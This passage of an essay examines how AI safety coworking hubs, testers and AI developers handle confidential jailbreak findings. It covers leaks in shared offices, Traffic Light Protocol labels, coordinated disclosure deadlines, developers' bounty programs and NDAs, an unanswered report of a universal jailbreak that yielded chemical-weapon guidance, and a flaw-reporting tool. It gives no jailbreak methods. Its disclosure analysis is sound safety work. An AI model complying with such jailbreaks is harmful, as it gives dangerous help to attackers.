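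In a hypothetical example of this difficulty, Maya tests AI models for a small non-profit that rents desks in such a building. She finds a universal jailbreak that works on models from two companies, Alder and Birch. Daniel, who works on Alder's safeguards, sits two desks away and often has lunch with her, but nobody from Birch works in the building.

### How findings spread around an office

Maya could reveal the jailbreak before she decides to tell anyone. Daniel might read it on her screen, or overhear her explaining it to a colleague. If she asks for help in the building's chat, everyone in the channel can see her message, including people she has never met. LISA invites even visiting members, who normally work elsewhere, to join its chat, according to its *Membership overview*.

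Someone discussing a sensitive finding in a shared workspace may not know who else is in the room. Lightcone, which ran a shared office in Berkeley from 2021 to 2023, counted visitors by their keycards, but estimated that the true total was 30% to 50% higher because members also brought guests without keycards. Mox, a coworking space in San Francisco, treats visiting staff of its partner organizations as full members and lets them attend members-only events. Its partners include FAR.AI, MIRI and the Tarbell Fellowship for journalists, so the audience at a members-only talk could include a reporter.

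Many people also have ties to several organizations. Henry Sleight works on special projects at Constellation. He has also researched jailbreaks, worked closely with Anthropic staff in a training program, and served on LISA's founding advisory board. Such ties are not improper, but they can make it hard to tell in what capacity someone is listening. If Daniel also had a university post, Maya might confide in him as an academic, but he would still know her secret when he went back to work at Alder.

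Information also leaves the building through personal relationships, and office rules don't cover what a couple who work for competitors tell each other at home. Ford writes in *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that it would be hard to find an AI safety researcher in the San Francisco Bay Area without close friends, coworkers or lovers in their own office or at a leading AI company.

In *How the AI safety technical landscape has changed*, an anonymous contributor mentions hearing rumours of unpublished, failed experiments on ways to supervise very capable AI systems. This kind of informal exchange might save another team months of work. But the contributor also found it confusing, since people who hear only that an experiment failed can't judge whether the idea was bad or the team made a mistake.

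### What the hubs gain

Shared workspaces accept these risks because they want people to talk. In testimonials for LISA, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research credits the office with several research collaborations, and Jessica Rumbelow of Leap Labs says she met the company's first full-time research hire there. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, found extra teachers at the last minute for workshops with the British government and was also working with a civil servant who regularly used the office. At Constellation, the Anthropic researcher Sam Marks says that talking to other researchers was essential to forming his views on the threats from AI.

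Hubs choose their own testimonials, so these show what is possible more than what is typical. Lightcone's organizers had less reason to advertise their office because they were closing it. One of them wrote that few new projects had come from collaborations there, except between people who already had a long history together. But he also interviewed 16 people who worked there and learned of several benefits he hadn't known about.

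LISA says it has a dedicated office partly for security, because some research conversations are unsuitable for an ordinary office. The office keeps out people unconnected to AI safety, but it doesn't separate evaluators from the companies they evaluate. LISA has hosted people affiliated with Anthropic as well as Apollo Research.

### What a casual tip does

Maya could lean over and tell Daniel everything about the jailbreak, and Alder might start work on a fix that afternoon. But if she then waited three days to report it to Birch, Birch's users would be exposed for longer than necessary, and Alder would meanwhile know about a weakness in its competitor's product.

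The tip could also break an NDA. If Birch had let the non-profit test an unreleased model in confidence, Maya would be giving Birch's confidential information to a competitor. If the NDA was with Alder, Daniel might still not be allowed to receive the results, and a broadly worded contract might restrict what Maya could tell Birch. She needs to know what her organization has signed before she speaks to anyone outside it.

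Daniel would be in a difficult position too. If Maya asks him to keep the tip to himself, he has to choose between breaking his word and leaving his employer's model exposed. If he stays silent and his team finds the same flaw a month later, Maya may suspect that he told them, and he will have no way to prove that he didn't.

Companies prepare much more carefully when they exchange such findings. In *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Frontier Model Forum says it worked for a year with its members' experts and lawyers to decide what they would share and what legal protection they needed. The agreement covers jailbreaks, so Alder could use it to warn Birch if both were members. But sharing is voluntary, so Maya should still tell Birch herself.

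A fairer order would be:

| Step | Whom Maya tells | What she tells them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One designated colleague at her non-profit | Everything, so that the colleague can confirm the result and check any contracts |
| 2 | The security contacts at Alder and Birch, at the same time | How to reproduce the flaw in their own model, and that at least one other company has it too |
| 3 | The security contact at any other company whose public model turns out to have the flaw | The same |
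| 4 | Daniel and other people in the building | Nothing, or one sentence that she and her colleague have agreed on |
| 5 | The public | Whatever is safe to publish after a fix or an agreed delay |

Maya should take the second step without first testing every other company's model, because Alder and Birch need the time. She can leave each company's name out of the other's report unless both agree to work together. If the colleague finds that a contract forbids a report, they should ask for permission immediately.

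If Daniel has already seen the jailbreak on Maya's screen, Alder may have a head start whatever she does. She should tell him that the jailbreak is confidential, agree with him that he may tell only Alder's security contact, and get the reports to both companies that day if she can.

### Agreeing terms before speaking

Maya could ask Daniel whether he can keep something confidential before she tells him anything. In *Can you keep this confidential?* (2020), Raemon argues that people are bad at both asking and answering this question, and that keeping a secret takes skills few people learn, though people assume it is easy and no burden. Raemon admits to sometimes blurting out private information before remembering it was private. One suggested technique for keeping an organization's secrets is to hold separate mental pictures of what is public and what is private, and to speak only from one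 of them. Raemon knew at least two people for whom this worked, but hadn't managed it personally.

Even a careful listener can't always agree to the terms in advance. Daniel doesn't know what he will hear, and if it is a flaw in Alder's model, he probably can't promise to hide it from his employer. So Maya first has to give him some idea of the subject. She could say it concerns the security of AI models and ask whether he would have to report it. If he says yes, she can stop before sharing any details.

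Event organizers can set the terms for everyone. AI Security Forum's *Information Sharing Policy* (2024) requires them to show each session's rule on a slide, announce it aloud and print it in the program. People who break the rule may lose their invitation to future events. This works well for a talk with a clear beginning, but less well at lunch, where someone may join a conversation partway through.

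Some of the forum's sessions use the Chatham House Rule, under which people may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it or who else was there. The rule protects a speaker who wants to be frank about an employer, but it would be wrong for Maya's jailbreak, because everyone present could pass on the method as long as they didn't mention her.

### The Traffic Light Protocol

Computer security teams use the *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* to label information by how widely it may be shared. A British government security center introduced the labels in 1999, and FIRST, an international association of security teams, now maintains them. The current version, TLP 2.0, took effect in August 2022 and has four labels, one of which has a stricter variant.

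| Label | Whom a recipient may tell | What it would mean for Maya's finding |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Nobody else; in a meeting, only the people present may know | Daniel couldn't tell the engineers who could fix the flaw |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's own organization who need to know | Alder's security contact could tell those engineers |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, and clients of the organization who need to know | Alder could also warn businesses it provides with security services |
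| TLP:GREEN | Others in the same community, but not through public channels | The finding could travel around the building and beyond it |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | Anyone could post it online |

AMBER+STRICT suits the reports to Alder and Birch. RED would stop the recipients from acting on them, even though it sounds safer. GREEN would suit a general reminder to lock screens, but it is far too loose for a working jailbreak. The calculation that Conjecture used for its staff gives only about an 8% chance that 250 people would all keep the jailbreak secret, if each had a 99% chance of doing so.

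A hub would have to define some of FIRST's terms before its members could rely on the labels. FIRST describes an organization as a group with formal membership and common policies, which can be as broad as all the members of an information-sharing body. A hub arguably fits this description, and if it does, AMBER+STRICT would let a recipient tell people throughout the building. The hub should say in writing that "organization" means a person's employer. It should also define "community", because otherwise GREEN covers the whole cybersecurity and defence community.

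Sharing warnings with clients is a problem for evaluators. FIRST defines clients as people or bodies that receive cybersecurity services from an organization. Suppose Birch sends Maya's non-profit a warning labelled AMBER, and Alder pays the non-profit to test Alder's safeguards. The non-profit could reasonably conclude that it may tell Alder, which has the same flaw and needs to protect itself. That might be a good outcome, but if Birch doesn't want Alder to be told, it has to label the warning AMBER+STRICT.

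In a chat message, the label must come directly before the information. Maya could also say the label first in conversation. Whoever shares the information must make sure recipients understand the label, and recipients must get permission before telling more people. FIRST did not design the labels to govern how information is stored or encrypted. The labels also carry no penalty of their own, so they mostly prevent misunderstandings between people who already intend to cooperate.

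### Everyday precautions

Maya could describe the result without the method by saying, "We found a weakness in more than one company's model and have reported it." Daniel could do little with that, but his follow-up questions could reveal the method. If he can think of 32 possible techniques, and each yes-or-no answer rules out half of those remaining, five answers are enough to identify the right one. Maya should settle on her sentence beforehand and decline to answer anything else, even when the answer is a harmless "no", because Daniel will notice if she denies the wrong guesses and goes quiet at the right one.

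Closed rooms prevent people from overhearing a conversation or seeing a screen by accident. FAR.Labs has one-person call booths and larger rooms that members can book, according to *Programs*. At LISA, organizations can reserve private offices when there is space, but the basic membership for individuals covers only communal areas. An independent tester may therefore have the least privacy, and also no colleague to consult. For written messages, Maya's team needs its own private channel, with a member list that somebody checks when people change jobs.

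It would also help if each organization named one person to receive sensitive reports. Maya then wouldn't have to reveal to Daniel that she had found something by asking him whom to contact at Alder. A hub could keep the list and include companies with no staff in the building, so that Birch isn't at a disadvantage again. Each contact needs a deputy for holidays. Someone who works for two competitors should not receive reports for either.

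Listeners have a responsibility too. *The Onion Test for Integrity* proposes that people and institutions should avoid misleading anyone about the information they keep private, partly by saying what kinds of information they keep private. When he joins the office, Daniel could tell people that he works on Alder's safeguards, that he has to report any flaw he hears about in Alder's models, and that he would rather not hear confidential details about its competitors. He should say this routinely, because if he mentions it only when a conversation gets interesting, people may guess why he brought it up.

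This would be the most useful of these precautions when Maya is tired or excited and forgets the others, because Daniel could stop her before she said too much. But it depends on him speaking up against his employer's interest, and a less scrupulous person would just listen.

### Respecting a secret one doubts

Suppose Daniel hears about the jailbreak anyway and thinks Maya is exaggerating the danger. *Don't Share Information Exfohazardous on Others' AI-Risk Models* argues for keeping quiet even then. An "exfohazard" is information that is safe for an individual to know but dangerous if widely known. The argument is mainly about ideas for building more powerful AI, but it applies to jailbreaks too.

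AI safety researchers disagree about what is dangerous. Some are presumably closer to the truth than others, but nobody can be sure who, and the best view may look absurd to most of their colleagues. If everyone repeats whatever they personally consider harmless, dangerous information will get out too, or researchers will stop confiding in anyone who doesn't already agree with them. Researchers can avoid both outcomes by generally respecting each other's secrecy.

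The author lets people talk about anything they already knew or later discover for themselves. Without this exception, a stranger could forbid people to mention birds by declaring them an exfohazard. Under this policy, telling someone a secret doesn't make them any more likely to spread it, so confiding in them is mostly safe.

In the comments, one reader asked what happens if Alice describes her own research and Bob, who has nothing to do with it, considers it hazardous. It would be unreasonable for Alice's listeners to need Bob's approval, and the author agreed that only the judgment of the person who shared the information should count. Another reader thought that this was just the ordinary duty to keep a secret. The author replied that people accept that a friend's personal secret belongs to the friend, but they see danger as a question of fact and so feel entitled to overrule someone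 who seems to be wrong about it.

The exception for independent discovery is hard to apply. As the author admits, a secret can influence someone's research without their noticing, so that they "discover" it and believe they would have done so anyway. One reader suggested replacing the exception with a time limit, so that someone who would have made the discovery a week later has to stay quiet for only a week. A reader who had misunderstood the policy offered a clearer wording with much the same effect, which forbids people to tell anyone the secret before they would have learned it without being told.

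Daniel can't know when Alder's team would have found the jailbreak themselves, and if he wants to talk about it, he has a motive to guess an early date. If the team looks for jailbreaks every day, he might convince himself that they would have found this one by Friday. It would be simpler for him and Maya to agree on a date.

Secrecy can also hide a mistake. Maya may have misread her test results, and someone outside her circle might see the error at once. Birch's users would also suffer if Maya swore Daniel to secrecy and then never reported the flaw. Daniel should therefore keep the method secret by default, but be free to challenge Maya privately and to ask for a second opinion from someone they both trust. If she doesn't warn an affected developer promptly, he should tell her that he will make sure someone does. Secrecy is still the better default because he can't take back a jailbreak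 once he has repeated it, and with these limits a few weeks of unnecessary silence usually does little harm.

### The rules that hubs publish

Few shared workspaces publish rules on what members may repeat. Constellation, LISA and FAR.Labs do not appear to have published a full usage agreement or set of security rules. Constellation's *Terms of Use* (2026) mention a code of conduct and separate agreements for using the building, which participants receive at or before acceptance. Those documents may cover confidentiality well, but an outsider deciding whether to share a finding with someone who works there can't check. The public terms also allow Constellation to use information that people send it about its programs or services with no duty of confidentiality, unless it has agreed to one in writing. Maya therefore shouldn't assume that a message to Constellation's own staff is confidential.

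AI Safety South Africa, a smaller group, has been more open. The March 2026 version of its *Code of Conduct* applies the Chatham House Rule by default in all of the group's spaces and requires members to respect confidential information. Penalties range from a private conversation to a permanent ban, and members can appeal. Outside AI, the *House Rules* of The Conduit, a private club, require members to respect the confidentiality of their dealings with each other. Neither document explains what to do with a dangerous technical finding, but newcomers can at least read either one before their first conversation and learn that confidentiality matters.

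The hubs could publish such rules with very little downside. They could leave out details that would help an intruder, such as how the locks work, and still publish the definitions of their labels, how to reach each organization's contact, and the procedure after a leak.

### Insularity and reputation

Without published rules, people rely on trust and reputation, which favours those who already belong. Ford describes funders and researchers living and working in "the same handful of buildings" in a few cities, where they can mistake groupthink for truth. She discloses that the main funder of Transformer, which published her piece, also funds many AI safety groups. She acknowledges that familiarity saves time. An independent researcher who was vetting applicants for his team told her that people he already knew were much easier to deal with. Her sources say people generally handle their conflicts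 of interest in good faith.

Insularity makes second opinions on sensitive findings less useful, just as it weakens a committee's vote. It also puts outsiders at a disadvantage. A student in another country who found Maya's jailbreak would have no one like Daniel to ask for the right contact, and might post it online after a week without a reply.

The way hubs choose members can make this worse. LISA's founders wrote that they would select people partly for "cultural fit", on the advice of a board drawn from member organizations, though they promised to support a variety of research and guard against groupthink. One of Lightcone's founders regretted giving in to social pressure to exclude people who were interesting but slightly awkward. He worried that the office had strengthened an inner circle, and said that many researchers found it hard to think clearly in Berkeley's social scene. His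 main reason for closing the office was that he had lost confidence in the wider movement around it, especially after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, so the closure doesn't show that shared offices in general are a bad idea.

Concern for reputation can deter leaks effectively in a small group. When FAR.Labs first invited applications in 2023, it had about 30 members, most of them from four organizations, according to *Announcing FAR Labs, an AI safety coworking space*. Someone who leaked a secret there would probably have to work every day alongside the people the leak harmed. In a building that 250 people use each week, many members barely know each other and a leak is harder to trace, so suspicion may fall on whoever is least popular.

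Reputation also protects people with power. If Daniel is senior at Alder and Maya hopes to work there, she may not complain when he repeats what she told him. A former OpenAI employee would speak to Ford only anonymously, for fear of professional retaliation. Someone who did the right thing by warning Birch against their friends' wishes might also lose invitations and job offers.

A hub can reduce these problems by letting someone independent hear complaints. AI Safety South Africa names an outside contact for complaints about its core team, but appeals against a penalty go to its own executive director. LISA can withdraw one employee's membership without expelling the rest of their organization, so it could act against Daniel alone, but it reserves "complete discretion" over these decisions. If someone wrongly accused Daniel of a leak, he would need to know what the accusation was and be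 able to respond to someone who doesn't depend on Alder or on Maya's employer.

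## Reporting a jailbreak to the developers it affects

A student who finds a jailbreak but knows nobody at the AI companies has to use whatever reporting channel each developer publishes and accept its terms. Software companies and the people who find security flaws in their products argued over such terms for years before settling on coordinated disclosure as a compromise.

### Deadlines in software security

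A finder first reports the flaw privately to the vendor. The vendor acknowledges the report, confirms the flaw is real and works on a fix during an embargo, when the finder doesn't disclose the flaw. Once the fix is out or the embargo has ended, the finder, the vendor or both publish the details so that users know to update and other researchers can learn from the mistake. A deadline set in advance stops a slow vendor from delaying the process indefinitely.

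Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* is a typical timetable. Project Zero looks for flaws in widely used products, including those of other companies. It gives a vendor 90 days to release a fix. If the vendor meets that deadline, the team waits another 30 days before publishing, so that users have time to install the fix.

| What the vendor does | When Project Zero publishes the details |
|---|---|
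| Releases a fix on day 47 | Day 77 |
| Releases a fix on day 83 | Day 113 |
| Misses day 90, but gets an extension and releases a fix by day 104 | Day 120 |
| Has no fix by day 90 and gets no extension | Day 90 |
| Releases a fix on day 5 for a flaw that attackers are already using | Day 35 |
| Misses day 7 for a flaw that attackers are already using, but gets an extension and releases a fix by day 10 | Day 37 |
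| Has no fix by day 7 for a flaw that attackers are already using and gets no extension | Day 7 |

When a flaw affects many vendors, the finder can ask a coordinator to contact them. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has done this since 1988. It takes the finder's report, arranges fixes with the affected vendors under an embargo, and publishes an advisory once the fixes are out. No single vendor controls the finding, so none can suppress it indefinitely.

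In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which it publicly names the vendor and the product about a week after reporting a flaw. It also publishes the date of the report and the deadline, but withholds the technical details. Willis (2025), who announced the trial, explained that fixes are often delayed in passing from one company to the next. For example, a chip maker may repair its software, but the phone makers that use the chip still have to build the repair into their own updates. Willis accepted that the trial would bring unwelcome attention to vendors who have nobody further down the chain to warn, but these vendors account for a minority of the flaws the team reports.

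### Why jailbreaks are harder to disclose

Vendors with the same software flaw often use the same code, and a coordinator can find out who uses it. A jailbreak may work on models whose developers share no code, so the finder has to try it on each one. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, a March 2025 proposal by Longpre and Appel, adds that many companies build products on someone else's model without the public knowing, which makes it hard to list everyone who should hear about a flaw.

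A fix may also be incomplete. A software patch usually corrects the faulty code, but a developer typically responds to a jailbreak by training the model or a classifier to recognize it, and a variation may still get through. The classifier that ended the Fable 5 suspension was aimed at one technique, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks. The finder and the developer therefore have to agree on what counts as fixed before they can set a publication date. Unlike a patch for ordinary software, a fix on the developer's own servers reaches every user at once, so nobody needs an extra 30 days to install it.

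A model can also give different answers to the same prompt. Suppose a jailbreak works on one attempt in ten. The developer installs a fix, tries the jailbreak 20 times and sees it fail every time. If the attempts are independent, the chance of 20 failures is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, even if the fix did nothing. The developer would need 29 failures in a row to bring that chance below 5%. An attacker who tries the jailbreak 20 times on the unfixed model has about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

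A rule that an attack must work reliably can exclude serious findings. In March, OpenAI (2026) introduced a public Safety Bug Bounty, which pays people who report certain flaws. It accepts attacks that hijack a user's AI agent only if they work at least half the time. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this threshold far too high because one success can do great damage. The threshold would be especially unsuitable for jailbreaks, since the attacker talks to the model directly and can keep trying. Longpre and Appel offer a better solution, in which the report states how often the bad output appears and the developer judges what that means.

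Proof that a jailbreak works can also be dangerous. A report about a software flaw might include code that opens a harmless program on the vendor's computer. But someone reporting a jailbreak that gives access to knowledge about weapons may have to produce a dangerous answer to prove it, then send that answer to an inbox without knowing who reads it. A careful finder could first send the method and a description of the answer, and share the answer itself only when someone on the right team asks for it.

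All this weakens the finder's main source of pressure, the threat to publish. Project Zero can credibly tell a vendor that it will publish on day 90, but someone with a jailbreak that helps people build biological weapons can't responsibly make that threat, and the developer knows it. The finder can still tell the public which developer received a report and when, as Project Zero is doing on a trial basis, and can tell governments and other developers more.

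### What each developer accepts

Gleave wrote his essay on jailbreak disclosure with Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety non-profit MATS who has found universal jailbreaks in several families of models. They wrote in August 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from their disclosure programs. The companies' published terms from 2025 and 2026 mostly support this.

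| Developer | Main public bounty | Other routes for a jailbreak | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Excludes jailbreaks | A private bounty for universal jailbreaks in biology | Application and NDA |
| Anthropic | Excludes jailbreaks | A private bounty for biology; a public program for hacking; an email address for other jailbreaks | Application and NDA for the private bounty only |
| Google | Excludes jailbreaks | Feedback buttons and a legal complaint form in its products | No promise to act |
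| SpaceXAI | Excludes jailbreaks | An email address | No published deadline for a reply |
| Meta | Covers only privacy and security flaws | No dedicated route known | None published |

The entry for Meta is based on a July 2025 comparison by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety.

OpenAI (2026) announced in July that its private bounty program, which had been due to end that month, would become permanent and cover its newest models. OpenAI also doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. Under the earlier rules, a tester had to find one prompt that got the model to answer five biology questions in a new conversation without setting off the moderation system to win the reward.

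Barton-Cooper and Gleave also write that a researcher who can't join a private bounty, or won't sign its NDA, has nowhere safe to report a jailbreak concerning weapons of mass destruction. This claim is too strong for Anthropic. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), which was still online in July 2026, Anthropic invites anyone to email in a jailbreak with enough detail to reproduce it. The May 2026 rules of its public bug bounty repeat the invitation but give a different email address. Neither document explains which to use, so the finder may have to guess. Gleave and Barton-Cooper found that they needed personal contacts to get the right team's attention, even though Gleave's organization tests models for several developers.

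Smaller companies are often harder to reach. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examines the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. Of these companies, 36% had no channel for reporting any kind of flaw, and only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies. Among the policies that did address AI flaws, 90% covered attacks that copy a model, but only 27% covered jailbreaks. Many of these companies build on a larger developer's model and may be unable to retrain it, but they could still pass a jailbreak report on to that developer or add a filter of their own.

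A finder who wants to be paid can also go to a third party such as 0DIN. Its *Program Scope* lists rewards of $500 to $1,000 for a jailbreak that gets past a model's safeguards, and up to $15,000 for extracting the model's internal parameters. The jailbreak rewards are much smaller than OpenAI's $50,000, but OpenAI pays that only for a universal jailbreak on a very demanding test.

### Google's reason for excluding jailbreaks

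Google's AI bounty pays up to $20,000 for attacks such as changing a victim's account or data. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, Google doesn't think a reward program is "the right format for addressing content-related issues", a category that includes jailbreaks. Google has argued that fixing these issues takes long-term work by people from several disciplines. It wants the program to collect reports of security flaws and abuse problems and to reward finders promptly.

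A bounty works best when each report describes a distinct bug that an engineer can fix. Jailbreaks are plentiful and overlap, so it can be hard to decide whether two reports describe the same weakness and who should get the money. Many are also trivial, and OpenAI does not pay for jailbreaks that only make a model rude or produce information anyone could find with a search engine.

These are reasons not to pay for every jailbreak, but they don't explain why Google has no proper channel for receiving the serious ones. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the feedback tools that Google recommends instead. One lets users give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but doesn't confirm that anyone has received the report. The other is a form for reporting illegal content, which warns that Google may take no action. Both deal with a single answer, so the finder can't explain a method that works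 on hundreds of questions.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also reject the claim that fixes must take a long time, because some techniques can block a whole class of jailbreaks using only a few examples. Anthropic's response to Amazon's report partly supports them. Under intense government pressure, the company had a new classifier within three weeks, but the classifier also blocked more harmless requests. A better fix might well need the long-term work that Google describes.

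### The unanswered report of October 2025

In October 2025 Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI, using the email address the company gave for such reports. He attached screenshots of several extremely harmful answers, including redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. By the time he and Gleave published their essay in August 2026, he had received only an automated reply.

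He had used the right address. An early 2026 version of xAI's contact file for security researchers lists it as the safety team's address for jailbreak reports. xAI says on its *Trust & Safety* page, "We take every report seriously."

This is one report, and xAI may have fixed the jailbreak without telling Barton-Cooper. But a finder who hears nothing can't tell whether the developer fixed the problem or ignored the report, and so can't judge whether it is safe to publish or whether to warn someone else. If Barton-Cooper had followed Project Zero's timetable, his 90 days would have run out by the end of January 2026. He and Gleave instead publicized xAI's silence but withheld the method, which put some pressure on the company without helping attackers.

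Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits may explain such silence. Legal scholars have warned that a company's written record of a risk could later help someone prove the company was negligent. As evidence that developers worry about liability, Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite OpenAI's support in April 2026 for a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm caused by AI, though OpenAI later retreated from that position. None of this shows why xAI didn't reply, and an understaffed safety team would explain it equally well. Fear of lawsuits could also be a reason to reply, since ignoring a detailed warning could look bad in court.

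### What the NDAs forbid

OpenAI and Anthropic respond to the testers they admit to their private bounty programs, but those testers must accept strict confidentiality terms. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) puts every prompt, model answer, finding and message under a non-disclosure agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote terms from Anthropic's program that forbid testers to disclose jailbreaks without the company's consent, even after it has fixed them. Neither agreement clearly allows a tester to warn another developer whose model has the same weakness. Before submitting to either program, a finder who already has a jailbreak that works on several companies' models should therefore get written permission to tell the other companies.

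Katie Moussouris, who examined Amazon's report for Anthropic, built Microsoft's first bug bounty. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote her as asking why anyone would sign an NDA to tell an organization about its faults, especially when they may not be paid. Some testers seem to agree. When OpenAI announced its biology bounty for GPT-5.5, many commenters on the technology forum Hacker News complained that participants would have no recourse if OpenAI rejected a valid finding. One wrote that the work suited their interests but the NDA was a lot to ask. These comments are weak evidence of how many skilled testers stay away, and the companies haven't published figures that would show the number.

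There are good reasons for some secrecy. If a tester posts a working jailbreak before the developer can fix it, anyone can use it to collect dangerous information. Barton-Cooper and Gleave agree that testers should wait, and would keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential. A private program can also give testers access to things the developer could not make public. In *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (May 2025), Anthropic offered selected testers early access to an unreleased safeguard, with up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak. It restricted entry so that it could give each tester timely feedback. OpenAI also has to keep its five biology questions secret, because they would be useless as a test once developers or testers could prepare for them.

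These reasons justify an embargo on the method and a lasting ban on sharing dangerous answers, but not permanent silence about the fact that a jailbreak existed and took, say, four months to fix. The public could use that information to compare developers, and an attacker would gain very little from it.

Secrecy with no end date can also backfire. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that frustrated researchers sometimes publish everything to get attention, take revenge or force a quick repair. Anthropic has warned that without legitimate channels that pay well, a malicious person who finds a jailbreak may prefer to sell it on the black market.

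### Anthropic's open program for hacking jailbreaks

When Anthropic restored Fable 5 at the end of June 2026, it announced a public program for reporting jailbreaks that help with hacking. Anyone can submit a report through HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, without applying or signing an NDA. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that people who find a jailbreak may publish it once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic, and may tell any other developer whose model has the same weakness. Anthropic doesn't pay for reports, and it launched the program only for Fable 5.

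Barton-Cooper and Gleave contrast this with Anthropic's closed program for biological and similar weapons. They think the difference comes from outside pressure, since the Fable 5 suspension gave Anthropic a strong incentive to show that it handled reports well. The suspension probably explains the timing, but the terms are older. Anthropic's 2025 disclosure policy already supported researchers' right to publish ordinary security flaws and promised never to stop them from reporting similar flaws to other companies. In 2026 Anthropic extended much the same terms to a type of jailbreak that security researchers were likely to find.

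The subject matter may be another reason for the difference. Once a software company has fixed a flaw that a jailbroken model found, a description of the flaw is much less useful to attackers, but a model's good answer about how to make a pathogen stays dangerous for years. That supports stricter rules for sharing such answers, though it doesn't explain why a biologist should be unable to tell a second developer that its model is vulnerable.

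Even under the open terms, the developer decides when a finding can be published. In its general policies, Anthropic asks finders to wait for its written confirmation before telling the public, but it sets no deadline for giving that confirmation. It promises to acknowledge ordinary security reports within three business days. In June it said it was setting up a team to monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, and that for the most severe jailbreaks it would start putting temporary protections in place as soon as it had confirmed the severity. These commitments to act quickly are useful, but a final date for publication, even a generous one with exceptions for dangerous details, would protect finders if Anthropic became less cooperative.

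### Legal protection for testers

Looking for jailbreaks means asking a model for things its developer forbids, so it usually breaks the terms of use. Longpre and Appel note that broad bans on "reverse engineering" or automated data collection can also deter researchers. They want developers to offer a safe harbor, a promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith and follow published rules. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), the longer paper behind their proposal, has 34 authors, including lawyers and security specialists, and supplies legal wording developers can adopt.

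It is unclear whether Anthropic's safe harbor covers jailbreaks. The safe harbor applies to research that follows the company's disclosure policy, which excludes adversarial testing of models. But a few lines later in the policy, Anthropic invites people to email in their jailbreaks. It probably would not sue someone who did so, since that would be very bad publicity, but it keeps sole discretion over who acted in good faith. Anthropic could remove the doubt by adding one sentence to the policy.

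Even a clear safe harbor has limits. Anthropic promises not to go to court, but it doesn't promise to leave the tester's account open, and losing access could end a research project. A developer also can't make promises for prosecutors or for its competitors, so someone who tries one jailbreak on five companies' models needs protection from all five.

### The two-stage proposal

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to make some changes immediately and build a shared institution later. In the first stage, each developer would rewrite its NDA so that testers can describe their work in general terms once a fix is in place or a set period has passed. The new NDA would also let testers notify governments and other affected developers. Reporting programs would run all year and cover every severe type of harm. Developers would share jailbreak data with each other more routinely, and each would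 publish its criteria for grading severity.

If a developer grades the jailbreak reports it receives, a finder who disagrees with a grade should be able to appeal to an independent expert. The developer could overrule the expert only with its leaders' approval, and would have to include such cases in its published statistics. This would address the complaint that developers play down their own flaws. The developer would still make the final decision, but would have to explain itself if it overruled the experts often, such as 40 times in a year.

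In the second stage, an independent clearinghouse would take over much of the work. A finder would submit one report, and the clearinghouse would check the finder's identity and grade the jailbreak by a common standard, with help from outside specialists. It would then notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo. After the embargo, it would help the finder publish, pay a bounty from a fund the developers support, and report how long each developer took to fix its models.

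The clearinghouse would most help people with no contacts, like the student. It would also settle which developer hears first, a problem Maya faced with Alder and Birch. But it would hold working, unfixed jailbreaks for many companies' models, which would make it an obvious target for thieves. It could limit the damage from a theft by deleting each method once the developers confirmed they could reproduce it.

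Identity checks would make it harder for criminals to pose as researchers, but some independent testers use pseudonyms and would rather post a jailbreak on social media than reveal their identity. The clearinghouse could accept anonymous reports and require identification only from people who want a reward or access to confidential material. The proposal also doesn't specify how long the embargo should last. Ninety days would be far too long for an easy jailbreak of a model that runs on a company's own servers, and it might never be safe to publish the full method for a jailbreak that works on open-weight models and helps with weapons.

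### FLARE-AI

FLARE-AI, a tool released on July 1, 2026, grew out of the March 2025 proposal and is an early attempt at its goal of getting each report to many recipients. Longpre and Appel had asked for a standard flaw report covering the system tested, how to reproduce the problem and which of the developer's policies it violates. Under their plan, a Disclosure Coordination Center would send each report to everyone affected, decide how long sensitive flaws stay secret and consider requests for more time.

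In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) audited 12 systems for reporting AI flaws or incidents, run by developers, security bodies and public databases. They found five problems, then designed their tool to address them.

| Problem | What the audit and interviews found | What FLARE-AI does |
|---|---|---|
| Channels are hard to find | Many AI researchers didn't know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels | Lists 15 reporting systems and when to use each |
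| Systems accept different things and use different categories | Some take only security flaws, others only harm that has already happened | Accepts every kind of flaw and sorts it with a few questions |
| Forms ask for too much or too little | One form has 7 fields and another 53; most don't ask which version of a model the finder used or how they reached it | Requires 6 fields and offers up to 30 |
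| Recipients rarely pass reports on | There was little evidence that developers share them with competitors | Prepares one report for many recipients |
| Some evidence is illegal to possess | Few systems give guidance on sexual images of children, whether real or AI-generated | Asks about this first and directs the finder to the proper authorities |

Only 3 of the 12 systems let people report anonymously. Almost none included a question about whether the finder had published the flaw or was about to, although recipients said they needed this information to decide what to handle first.

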